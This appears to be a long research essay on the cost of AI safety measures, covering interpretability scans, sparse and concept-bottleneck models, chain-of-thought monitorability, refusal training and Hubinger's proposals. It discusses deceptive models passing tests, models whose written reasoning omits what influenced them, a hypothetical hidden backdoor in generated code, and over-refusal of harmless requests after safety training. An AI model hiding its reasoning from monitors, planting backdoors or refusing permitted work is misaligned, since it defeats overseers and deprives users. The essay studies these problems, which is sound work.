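Amodei argues for interpretability on the grounds that a model's behaviour is poor evidence of whether it is deceptive. A deceptive model may behave well in tests, and asking it whether it is deceptive is "a bit like" asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He wants the equivalent of a brain scan that is very likely to find a wide range of problems, including lying, power-seeking and ways around a model's safeguards. As early evidence, he describes an experiment in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

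In the essay, Amodei set Anthropic the goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He would also "bet strongly" on a reliable scan within 5 to 10 years, but feared that extremely capable AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He argued that if democracies had a lead of one or two years over their rivals, they could use part of it to get interpretability ready. That time would be very valuable, because at the doubling rate used above, AI with a one-year lead could do tasks about ten times as long as its rivals could, and AI with a two-year lead about a hundred times as long. He did not want a law requiring scans yet, because nobody could say what it should require companies to do.

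Researchers had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, they had found at most 3% of the concepts in Sonnet. A scan that covers so little of a model can reveal a problem, but finding none is only weak evidence that the rest of the model has none.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding how models work, but has since shifted to research likely to improve safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). This includes catching misaligned behaviour as it happens and finding its causes afterwards. Such work can help a company decide what to repair even if it doesn't show that nothing else is wrong. Lindsey also says internal checks are becoming more valuable because newer models can do more of their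 thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found this in Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

Nobody can design an inspection for a failure that nobody has thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described new kinds of failure in a model that staff were using for long tasks, which the company's tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what it had learned and then restored limited use. The model would have passed an interpretability check before release unless the check happened to detect whatever caused the failures.

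Work from late 2026 suggests that models may be easier to interpret than Amodei and others had thought. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because individual neurons, the units that each produce one number inside a model, seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that they misread the evidence. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves, and estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023, with weaker tools and an older model, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

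In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron may still respond to unrelated subjects at different times. For example, one neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

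In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons directly, with no extra training or labelled examples. Neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that the researchers had trained into models. They also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. If these results hold for the leading models, developers could skip training autoencoders, which accounts for much of the computing in a project like *Gemma Scope*. They might use neurons for a quick first inspection and still train classifiers where missing a problem would be serious.

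Larger models still have more neuron activity to inspect. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that only a small share of neurons matter for any one token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. For a 1,000-token answer from the largest model, inspectors would have to account for 286 million activations. Only other AI models could read that many, so the inspection would also depend on whether those models could be trusted.

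## What does it cost to build models whose workings can be read?

A developer can build a model that is easier to read, rather than inspecting an ordinary one after training. Researchers have tried removing most of the connections inside the model, making it predict through named concepts, and keeping its reasoning in written text. Removing connections multiplies the computing needed by at least a hundred. The other two methods add far less computing, but they leave more of the model unreadable.

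### Models with most of their weights set to zero

In an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models, a neuron can connect to thousands of others, so its effect on an answer is hard to trace even when its job is clear. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers that OpenAI trained with most of their weights at zero, which effectively removes most of the connections. After each training step, the program kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

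The models learned only from Python code. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a string of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while still leaving enough to do the task well. They called the remaining part a circuit. Circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

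The circuit for quotation marks needs only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another identifies its kind. A later part of the network copies that information to where the string has to close. The researchers worked out three circuits in this detail, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. At that rate, explaining a thousand circuits would take one person more than four years.

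The labour is a small problem compared with the computing. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and to run as ordinary models of similar capability. By Leike's measure, that is a performance tax of 9,900% to 99,900%. Leike thought a hundredfold tax might be acceptable for alignment research inside a laboratory, but no company could sell a product with a tax that high.

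Better engineering could recover some of this lost efficiency. Many neurons stop working during training, and the program still calculates updates for all the weights it is about to set to zero. But Gao and colleagues doubt that these sparse models will ever approach the efficiency of ordinary ones, and they rule out building a leading model this way.

Later work has not closed the gap. Widening the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the models more capable and easier to read. But the abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* still describes going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many of the remaining nonzero weights can be explained individually. This makes sparse models easier to read but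 no more efficient, and the study also used small models.

A cheaper option is to keep the ordinary model and train a sparse one beside it, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. In an early test, researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to choose the other mark. A developer could limit the sparse model to a narrow subject such as deception. Customers would still use the ordinary model at its usual price, and the developer would have the sparse model as one more tool for inspecting it.

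### Predictions that pass through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first scores its input on a list of concepts that people understand, and then predicts from those scores alone. In the simplest version the prediction is a weighted sum:

score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_n c_n

As an example with invented figures, suppose such a model judges whether a film review is favourable. It scores the review 0.9 for "praises the acting", which has a weight of 2, and 0.5 for "complains about the length", which has a weight of −1. The total is 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3, so the model calls the review favourable, and a reader can trace that result to the two scores and their weights.

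A concept bottleneck model loses any information that its list of concepts leaves out. *Chat-CBM* (2025) notes that these models often predict less well than ordinary ones. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to add an unlabeled channel for the remaining information. This recovers some performance, but part of each prediction then passes through a channel that readers can't interpret from labels.

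The company Guide Labs has applied the idea to Steerling-8B, a general language model with 8 billion weights. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports the company's own results. Guide Labs drew up a list of more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and trained a model to label over a trillion tokens of text with them. It then placed a concept module between the main network and the output layer. The score of each possible next word splits exactly into contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. The module makes up 4% of the weights, and the company expects that share to fall below 1% in the largest models.

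Guide Labs trained models with and without the module, using amounts of computing that varied a thousandfold. It reports a small loss in performance that did not grow with scale. If this holds for much larger models, a leading developer would lose proportionally no more performance than a small one.

The company also compared Steerling with other open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing in training. Steerling's average benchmark score was within about 10% of theirs. This comparison is a poor measure of the tax because Steerling's shorter training would probably have lowered its score even without the concepts. The models also differ in their training data and, in some cases, in how they generate text.

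Labelling the data adds to the development tax, though perhaps not much. If the labelling model were a tenth of Steerling's size, processing a trillion tokens would add about 2.5% to the computing used for training. A developer could also reuse the labels for later models.

### A smaller model that writes more

Written reasoning improves a model's performance enough to offset much of its cost. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that on some benchmarks a model without it would need ten times as much training compute to do as well. Keeping the reasoning readable puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage only when a less readable alternative would be cheaper or better.

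One alternative is a larger model that writes less. Larger models do more calculation per token, so less of their reasoning has to appear as text. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which announced the paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, compares larger models that reason briefly with smaller ones that reason for longer. OpenAI pretrained a family of models using amounts of computing that spanned a hundredfold range, trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same tasks, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. Another model, the monitor, used the chains of thought to try to predict facts about each model's behaviour, such as whether it had relied on a hint. Among models with equal scores in mathematics, science and programming, the smaller ones that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor.

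The computing for an answer is roughly proportional to the number of weights the model uses per token, N, times the number of tokens it writes, T. The extra computing is therefore

(N_small × T_small) / (N_large × T_large) − 1

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the larger model has 100 billion weights and generates 2,000 tokens, while the smaller one has 20 billion and needs 16,000 tokens to reach the same score. The smaller model generates eight times as many tokens with a fifth of the weights, so it uses 1.6 times the computing, and the tax is 60%. If it needed only 10,000 tokens, the tax would be zero. The true figure depends on which two models a developer compares, but OpenAI found that the smaller model needed more computing.

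A company could instead use that 60% to let the larger model reason for longer. The larger model would then score slightly higher than the smaller one with the same amount of computing. OpenAI considers the smaller model's lower score a small loss for a large gain in monitorability, and thinks developers may need to accept it as the stakes rise.

The calculation leaves out training cost and waiting time, which both matter commercially. The smaller model is cheaper to train, which helps a company that has not already trained the larger one. But customers wait longer for its answers. Even if it wrote each token three times as fast as the larger model, its answer would take 2.7 times as long. OpenAI's evidence is also limited, because OpenAI trained each model only once and measured capability on the kinds of task it had trained them for.

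Keeping reasoning readable also restricts training. According to OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, rewarding a model for reasoning that passes a monitor's checks can at first make it more capable and better aligned. Too much of this training makes the text a poor guide to what the model is doing, so a careful developer gives up some of the gain. Training a model to reason briefly saves computing but can remove information a monitor needs. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes an extra stage of training that restored much of this information, which could replace part of an ongoing cost with a one-time cost.

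A developer can also have a model produce more readable text only where it is needed. OpenAI found that asking a model about its answer afterwards gave monitors more information. If a company asked follow-up questions about 5% of answers, and each follow-up took half as much computing as the original answer, total computing would rise by 2.5%.

Publishing the reasoning also has a commercial cost, because rivals can train their own models on it. But companies can read the reasoning themselves without showing it to customers. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives customers only summaries, and that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models leave the reasoning out by default.

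### The savings from reasoning without text

Some experimental models pass their activations from one reasoning step to the next without turning them into words. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that such methods typically use only about ten steps; a 500-token written chain of thought would be 50 times longer. *Latent Thought Flow* (2026) claims a better balance of accuracy and computing than written reasoning. But the evidence comes from small models. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes 8 billion weights as large-scale for this research, and its tests include primary-school problems from GSM8K. Savings on short problems may not carry over to an agent that works for days.

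A less radical method is the looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it produces each token. Kahn (2026), in a *Fortune* article on safety experts' worries about the design of OpenAI's Astra, cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing. If that were typical, a developer that refused to use looping would need 100% to 900% more computing to get the same performance, and that increase would be its tax.

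Other accounts suggest a much smaller saving. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, explains that looping mainly saves memory. The open model Nanbeige4.2-3B, for example, runs 22 blocks of layers twice, so it stores the weights of only 22 blocks but does about as much calculation as a model with 44. Its developers found that a third pass improved the model too little to justify the extra computing.

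The September 2026 blog post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites research in which running a block twice made a model perform like one 1.38 times its size. Running the whole network twice would double the calculation, while a larger ordinary model could get the same result with 38% more. On those figures, a developer with enough memory for the larger model would lose nothing by avoiding loops.

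Leading models may already use some looping. The Information, a technology publication, reported shortly before GPT-6 Astra's release that OpenAI had built the model this way. Raschka thought this highly likely, although OpenAI had not confirmed it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said only that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Depth is the number of calculations that must run one after another to produce a token. Astra still writes a chain of thought. Raschka points out that looping doesn't remove written reasoning, though a looped model may need less of it, as a larger model would.

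Kahn reports that OpenAI's researchers said they had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. If more loops would have made the model better or cheaper, OpenAI gave up some competitiveness for that legibility. The blog post gives some reason to think the loss is small. The blogger, who had not read most of the research on looped models, asked Anthropic's Fable model to summarise it. According to the summary, a published model with 3.5 billion weights averaged 32 loops in training, but the largest published one, with 20 billion, uses two. Using few loops may therefore be the efficient choice anyway, though the summary cites no direct test on models as large as the leading ones.

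### Does the model rely on the part people can read?

The cheaper designs have been tested on larger models, but the evidence that people are reading what drives the model's behaviour is weaker.

| Design | Reported cost | Scale of the evidence | Does the model rely on the readable part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly zero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computing | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | Yes, on simple tasks |
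| Named concepts | A small loss, by the developer's account | Up to 8 billion weights | Partly, since unnamed information also contributes |
| Readable reasoning | More computing per answer, or slightly lower scores | OpenAI's reasoning models | Often on hard tasks, less on easy ones |

Gao and colleagues directly tested whether the model relied on the circuits they had identified. The model could still do the task when they froze everything outside a circuit at its average value, but performance collapsed when they froze only the circuit. One circuit measured how deeply a list was nested by averaging over the preceding text, which implied that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. The full model did fail on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar capability.

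Named concepts give weaker assurance. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that a component which predicts a concept may also carry other information. A component labelled "formal tone", for example, could also carry a guess about the writer's profession. Steerling's module also comes after the main network, so it shows which concepts contributed to a word but not how the network arrived at them.

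Written reasoning is most informative when the model needs it to do the task. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* tested models with hints to the answer. Models that used a hint that was hard to decode wrote out the decoding, but they often used easy hints without mentioning them. However, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found, in tests of harmless behaviour, that written reasoning can fail to reveal what influenced an answer even when the model needed to write to reach that answer.

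*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's written reasoning doesn't have to be complete for a monitor to follow it. A model doing a long multiplication may not write down that 2 × 2 = 4, but the monitor already knows this. The argument applies only to gaps that the monitor can fill from its own knowledge. If the model leaves out its reason for a harmful action, the monitor may not be able to infer it.

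## Can a safer design be more useful, so that the cost is negative?

Some safety measures may also make a system better at its job, in which case a company would adopt them even if it cared nothing about safety. Lightman and colleagues reported such a gain in mathematics, and Bengio expects one from Scientist AI. In an older case, which is the best documented, training language models to follow instructions made them much more useful, but people disagree about whether it made them safer in the way that matters.

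A claim that the alignment tax is negative can be tested only if it specifies a safety property, a capability and a baseline. An example is the claim that a model invents fewer facts than the same model without the safety training, and that customers prefer its answers. This may be true even if the training has made the model worse at translation.

The formula must also allow negative results, and the one in *SAVeR²* does not. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts the score after safety training from the score before it, so a model that improves from 60 to 62 has a tax of −2.

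### What people preferred about InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's labellers compared answers to prompts that mostly came from its customers. They preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion weights, the labellers chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

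The small model uses less than 1% as much computing per token as GPT-3, so if their answers are about the same length, its performance tax by Leike's measure is roughly −99%.

The same training lowered the models' scores on two reading tests, on a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, and on translation from French to English. OpenAI reduced these losses by mixing ordinary pretraining examples into the reinforcement learning, eight for every attempt the model made. InstructGPT then beat GPT-3 at choosing continuations but remained behind on reading and translation, so the tax was positive for those tasks even though it was negative for the work customers wanted.

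The safety results also depend on which property is measured. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The results for toxicity were different. OpenAI had the largest models continue short texts, with or without an instruction about tone, and a program scored the continuations from 0 to 1.

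| Instruction about tone | GPT-3's toxicity | InstructGPT's toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.400 |

Training made InstructGPT better at following instructions, including instructions to be offensive. The paper describes this as perhaps the models' greatest limitation, since they usually follow an instruction even if it could lead to harm. InstructGPT has a negative tax if the safety property is following the user's instructions, but if the property is refusing to help a user who wants to do harm, the training made the model more useful and less safe.

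### Small models pay and large ones gain

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* describes a simpler intervention, a prompt placed before each task that presented the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Small models did significantly worse with the prompt, but models with 13 and 52 billion weights did noticeably better. On another test, Lambada, the prompt caused a small loss at every size, though changing the question format affected the scores much more.

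Anthropic found a similar pattern with reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2022. Models with fewer than about 10 billion weights lost some capability, while larger ones gained. Anthropic's explanation was that behaving well is one more skill, and large models can learn new skills without forgetting old ones.

Some kinds of safety training reduce capability even in large models. Huang and colleagues trained reasoning models with 32 billion weights, well above Anthropic's threshold, to refuse harmful requests, and the models lost a great deal of capability.

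### The case for seeking a negative tax

LessWrong's glossary treats an alignment tax of zero as the best possible outcome. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a September 2024 essay by Cameron Berg and colleagues at AE Studio, argues that a negative tax would be better, because companies are going to build more capable AI whatever safety researchers do. At zero tax, a company that doesn't care about safety has no reason to choose the safer method. If the safer method is also more capable, that company has to adopt it to keep up.

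Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the essay's main example. Researchers developed it partly for safety, and all the leading companies now use it because it makes their products better. The essay also cites OpenAI's o1 as evidence that rewarding each step of reasoning helps both safety and capability, though OpenAI has not published how it trained o1. A more speculative suggestion is to build AI that takes others' interests into account as part of its own goals. According to the essay, such an AI would be safer and easier for people to work with.

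The essay drew several objections. One commenter questioned its baseline. An agent that checks each planned action for its cost, chance of success and ethical consequences may do better than one that checks nothing, but it would be slightly faster without the ethical check. The fair baseline is therefore an agent that checks only cost and success, and relative to that agent the tax is small but positive. Likewise, the commenter argued, a model trained on human feedback would probably be at least as capable if the people comparing answers were told to reward only helpfulness and ignore harm.

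This objection is convincing because it separates the training that customers would pay for anyway from the training done for safety. InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3 reflects both kinds together, and most of the gain probably came from the first. Berg and colleagues replied that some techniques inherently improve both safety and capability, so nobody can remove the safety and keep the capability. That may be true of a particular technique, but showing it would require a comparison with the best version that leaves safety out.

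Another reader pointed out that money spent on safety could have been spent on something else. As an invented example, suppose a safety technique costs $1 million and pays for itself by raising sales by 2%, but another use of the same money would raise them by 5%. A company that chooses the safety technique gives up the additional 3%.

The sharpest disagreement was about whether human feedback improves safety. One critic argued that it teaches models to avoid actions that people can recognise as bad, which hides the remaining failures, and that it speeds up AI development by making AI more profitable. Berg and colleagues answered that without such training, leading models would explain how to make anthrax to anyone who asked. But InstructGPT was also trained on human feedback, and it generally did what it was told. Models refuse such requests because their training rewards harmlessness as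 well as helpfulness, and the dispute is over the cost of rewarding harmlessness.

Someone else in the discussion gave a hypothetical example of a positive tax. A model without safety training might write professional code with a subtle, deliberate backdoor, while a safety-trained model would reliably write beginner's code with no backdoor. Customers of leading models don't face this choice, which is some evidence against a large tax. It is weaker evidence about safety, because a customer can see at once that code is clumsy but may never find a well-hidden backdoor.

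### Refusal training and lost reasoning

Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a better test than InstructGPT, because refusing is clearly a safety property and customers rarely ask for it. Huang and colleagues trained a model separately on two sets of 1,000 examples. Each took 15 minutes or less on eight processors, so the development tax was tiny, but the performance tax was large. On a 30-question mathematics competition, the model's score fell from 12 right answers to 9 after training on refusals with long reasoning, and from 12 to 4 after training on short, immediate refusals.

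The longer examples improved reasoning on some tests, according to their developers, but Huang and colleagues found a loss on all three tests they used. They suspected that a model loses less when the safety examples resemble its own way of reasoning, since the model most closely related to the source of the examples lost only about one point.

Newer methods cause much smaller losses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that several of them reduce the losses but still leave a slight drawback. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that adding text about well-behaved AI to the training data only marginally affects general capabilities.

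*SAVeR²*, from November 2026, comes closest to a negative tax. It trains a model on safety and reasoning problems together. At each update, it compares the weight change that would improve safety with the one that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that would harm reasoning. The scores below are averages over five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge.

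| Weights in the model | Before | After | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.94 | 47.39 | −1.45 |
| 7 billion | 65.50 | 64.82 | 0.68 |
| 14 billion | 73.35 | 73.84 | −0.49 |

The researchers also trained DeepSeek's full R1 model, which has 671 billion weights. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 86.6 to 85.3, while its score for safe reasoning rose from 38 to 73.

Two of the taxes in the table are negative, but the baseline is too weak to establish a gain. The safety training included practice in mathematics and programming that the original models did not get. A fairer baseline would be the original models given the same practice without the safety examples. If the smallest model had scored 49 after that practice alone (an invented figure), its tax would be 1.6 points rather than −1.45.

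The five tests also don't measure wrongful refusals. The 7-billion-weight model originally refused 4.7% of harmless requests that looked suspicious. After the training it refused 22.3%, or 47.7% when the training left out special examples of harmless requests. Ordinary requests would trigger far fewer refusals than these, which were chosen to look suspicious, but wrongful refusals still make the model less useful, even though its mathematical ability hasn't declined.

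### When the lost ability is the danger

Moonshot deliberately limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. The company had found that its models became better at hacking with more training, although nobody had set out to teach them. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

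The released model scored 81% on Moonshot's hacking test, compared with 90.5% for the version trained with that material. Each version had three attempts to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code that the model chose.

Moonshot accepted the loss because it planned to publish the model's weights. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor users and cut off the ones who misuse it, but it can do neither once others have downloaded the weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot did not want its open weights to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By the company's own count, reported by Constantin, DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7% on the same test.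 Leaving out the security material put Kimi behind that model, which it would otherwise have beaten.

The safer version of Kimi can't be better at hacking, because losing that ability is the safety gain. It could be less competitive if the change also damaged its ordinary programming. This version, which Moonshot released, scored 65.7% on a test of programming agents, close to the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so any damage left it close to the leading models. But Moonshot's published comparison of the two versions covers only hacking, so the score doesn't show whether the other version would have done better or worse.

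The safety gain was also modest. The previous model, K3, solved 33.3% of the hacking tasks, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Maier points out that 81% is still a high score for a model that anyone can download. Removing more of the skill might have reduced the model's usefulness more, because a programmer who finds flaws to repair them needs much of the same knowledge as an attacker.

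### Young's geometry of the trade

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) models mathematically when safety and capability conflict. A model's activations at one layer form a point in a space with many dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and a capability to another. Safety training moves the point. The distance it moves in the safety direction is the gain in safety, ΔS, and the distance it moves in the capability direction is the change in capability, ΔC.

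Developers usually penalise training that changes a model too much, so the total distance has a limit, B. The developer has to divide this limited amount of change between the two aims. If α is the angle between the two directions, the largest possible gain in safety is

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

Setting B to 1 gives these results for three angles:

| Change in capability | Most safety at 60° | Most safety at 90° | Most safety at 120° |
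|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| +0.5 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

At 90°, the developer can get all the available safety without changing capability. At 60°, the training that gives the most safety also raises capability by 0.5, so the tax is negative. At 120°, the same gain in safety lowers capability by 0.5, but a developer who refuses to lose any capability can still get 87% of the available safety.

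Young defines the tax rate as cos²α, which is 0.25 at both 60° and 120°. The rate therefore measures how closely safety and capability are connected, but not whether improving one helps or hurts the other. Any gain in safety requires a loss of capability at 180°, when the two directions are opposite. The paper instead places this case at an angle of zero, where its own formula makes ΔS equal to ΔC, so the two rise together.

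The more useful prediction concerns size. Under certain assumptions about how models store concepts, the tax rate is approximately

τ = τ₀ + m′/d

where d is the number of dimensions and m′ is the number of capabilities that have no real connection with safety. The second term comes from crowding, since a model has to store more concepts than it has dimensions, and unrelated ones end up overlapping. With 40 such capabilities, an invented number, it would be 1% in a model with 4,000 dimensions and 0.25% in one with 16,000. The first term, τ₀, comes from the tasks themselves and doesn't shrink. Young's examples are persuasive writing, which uses the same skills as manipulation, and advanced chemistry, which uses the same knowledge as making dangerous compounds.

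Researchers could test whether crowding or a conflict in the task causes the performance loss by measuring the loss for each capability across a family of models. If the loss keeps falling as the models grow, the cause is crowding, and if it levels off, the conflict is probably in the task. Anthropic's 10-billion-weight threshold partly fits crowding, which would explain why the loss disappeared but not why large models gained. Hacking looks like an example of a conflict in the task.

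Young has not yet tested these predictions. The earlier results that the paper cites, including the finding that reasoning suffers more than other abilities, fit the theory, but Young acknowledges that they would fit any theory in which the conflict varies by degree. The formula applies only to small changes and to a model's average behaviour, so withstanding determined attackers probably reduces capability more than it predicts. It also takes the safety direction as given, so a developer could move a model far towards polite refusal without losing capability and still leave a hidden aim untouched.

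### Which kinds of safety have paid for themselves

There is good evidence of a negative tax for training models to follow instructions and not invent facts, at least compared with a model that has had no such training. Step-by-step grading improved the choice of answers in mathematics. Users benefit from these properties in ordinary work, so companies have reason to pay for them whether or not they also prevent serious harm.

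Refusing harmful requests has not made models more useful in the same way. The best recent methods bring the loss in reasoning ability close to zero, but the models still refuse some legitimate requests. A company may profit from refusals by avoiding lawsuits or scandals, but none of these tests measures that benefit.

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) distinguishes an agent's ability to do a task from two further properties, staying within the authority the user has granted and resisting hostile instructions. Customers would presumably pay for an agent that never deletes an account without permission, so restraint could earn a developer more than it costs. But the paper argues that the usual tests don't measure restraint, because they record only whether a model refuses or complies. It also cites a case in which a model trained to resist attacks was less safe than the original. A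 developer in that position would pay for the training without getting a safer model.

The claim that protection against hidden aims makes an AI more useful is still only an argument, both for Scientist AI and for the proposal to build concern for others into an AI's goals. An experiment could give two copies of a model the same training to be helpful, add the safety property to one, and compare their work. Checking that the property was really there would be harder, since good behaviour in tests would not prove it.

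## Which designs do researchers and developers judge too costly to adopt?

The most detailed comparison of safe designs by competitiveness dates from 2020, when Hubinger assessed 11 proposals for advanced AI. Besides safety, Hubinger asked whether a developer could afford to train each system and whether the result could do the work people want. Nobody had built most of the systems, so Hubinger relied on argument and concluded that a proposal would be competitive if some fact about AI or the economy turned out a certain way. Several of those facts are clearer now than in 2020, when the paper's example of a successful predictive model was GPT-2.

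### Four proposals and their conditions

Microscope AI would use a model as a source of knowledge for people. A developer trains a model to predict some body of data, checks that it is only predicting, and then studies its internals to find out what it has learned. For example, a model trained on hospital records might have learned a link between two drugs and kidney failure that no doctor had noticed. Hubinger thought developers could train the predictor competitively but did not know what it would cost to extract the knowledge.

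The greater doubt was whether better-informed people could replace AI agents. Hubinger thought they could if advanced AI was mainly used to make a small number of important decisions, such as those involved in running a company or directing AI research. For example, a hypothetical $200 consultation would add little to the cost of a $10 million investment but would be too expensive for deciding whether one email is spam.

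STEM AI would learn only from abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. It would know little about people, which would make it worse at deceiving them but would also rule out most commercial uses. Hubinger thought that advances in fields such as protein folding or nanotechnology could be worth more than everything else AI might do, and the proposal is competitive if those advances are the reason for building advanced AI. However, STEM AI can't help to align later systems, since that requires thinking about people. It could also speed up the development of dangerous AI without making such AI easier to align.

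Narrow reward modelling confines an agent to one kind of task. People rate its behaviour, a reward model learns from the ratings, and the agent stops when it meets a situation too unlike its training. Training could be affordable because ratings are easier to collect than demonstrations. But the design can compete only if customers can manage with many specialised systems, either because general ones are impractical or because the economy doesn't need them.

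Several of the other proposals use amplification, in which a person answers questions with a model's help and the developer trains the model to imitate the answers the two produce together. Repeating this should make the model steadily more capable. Amplification fails if some problems need a flash of insight and can't be divided into easier parts.

One version, amplification alongside reinforcement learning, has the same weakness but could be cheaper to train. The developer trains an ordinary agent by reinforcement learning, along with a second model that answers questions and learns to tell a person whatever they need to predict the agent's actions. The developer then discards the agent and releases only the second model. Letting the agent learn with few restrictions could reduce the cost, but the developer has to pay for both models. This version is therefore competitive only if the second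 model can learn to explain the first without too much extra training, and if people can divide the hard problems into parts.

### How the conditions have turned out

Hubinger left open whether powerful AI would need reinforcement learning or whether predicting text would be enough. Leading developers now depend on reinforcement learning. When OpenAI tightened its security in August 2026, it held back work that included its largest planned reinforcement learning run. This doesn't prove that other methods would have failed, since no developer is known to have spent as much on an alternative. But a company that avoided reinforcement learning would now give up a method its rivals use for their best models. That makes Microscope AI and amplification by imitation alone look less competitive than they did in 2020. The version with two models can use reinforcement learning in training, although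 the released model still has the limits of amplification.

Extracting knowledge from a model is still an obstacle for Microscope AI. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), described interpretability as a young field that could not yet reliably reveal a model's reasoning to an overseer. Much of the demand for AI has also turned out to be for work with many small steps, such as software engineering, where Microscope AI would help least.

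The condition for STEM AI is harder to check. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and Shah and colleagues consider its grasp of them far better than any person's. A system confined to one science can therefore be very useful. But many of the AI systems now used for mathematics and programming are general language models, which are trained on human writing and contain a lot of information about people. Claude's proofs about software libraries, for example, are evidence of demand for technical work, but they don't show that a model without this background could do it as well.

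There is some reason to doubt that it could. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning succeeded with a model that could already solve some of the problems after ordinary pretraining, but achieved little with smaller models. A STEM AI would have to reach the same starting point from technical problems alone. Users would also have to state each request in technical terms, and work on guaranteed safe AI has shown how easy it is to get such statements wrong.

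STEM AI also can't do alignment research, the use for which a high alignment tax is easiest to accept. Leike thought a laboratory could tolerate a tenfold or hundredfold tax on AI that did this research. Shah and colleagues expect AI to take over more safety research if progress accelerates, so a developer following their plan would need a less restricted system as well as STEM AI.

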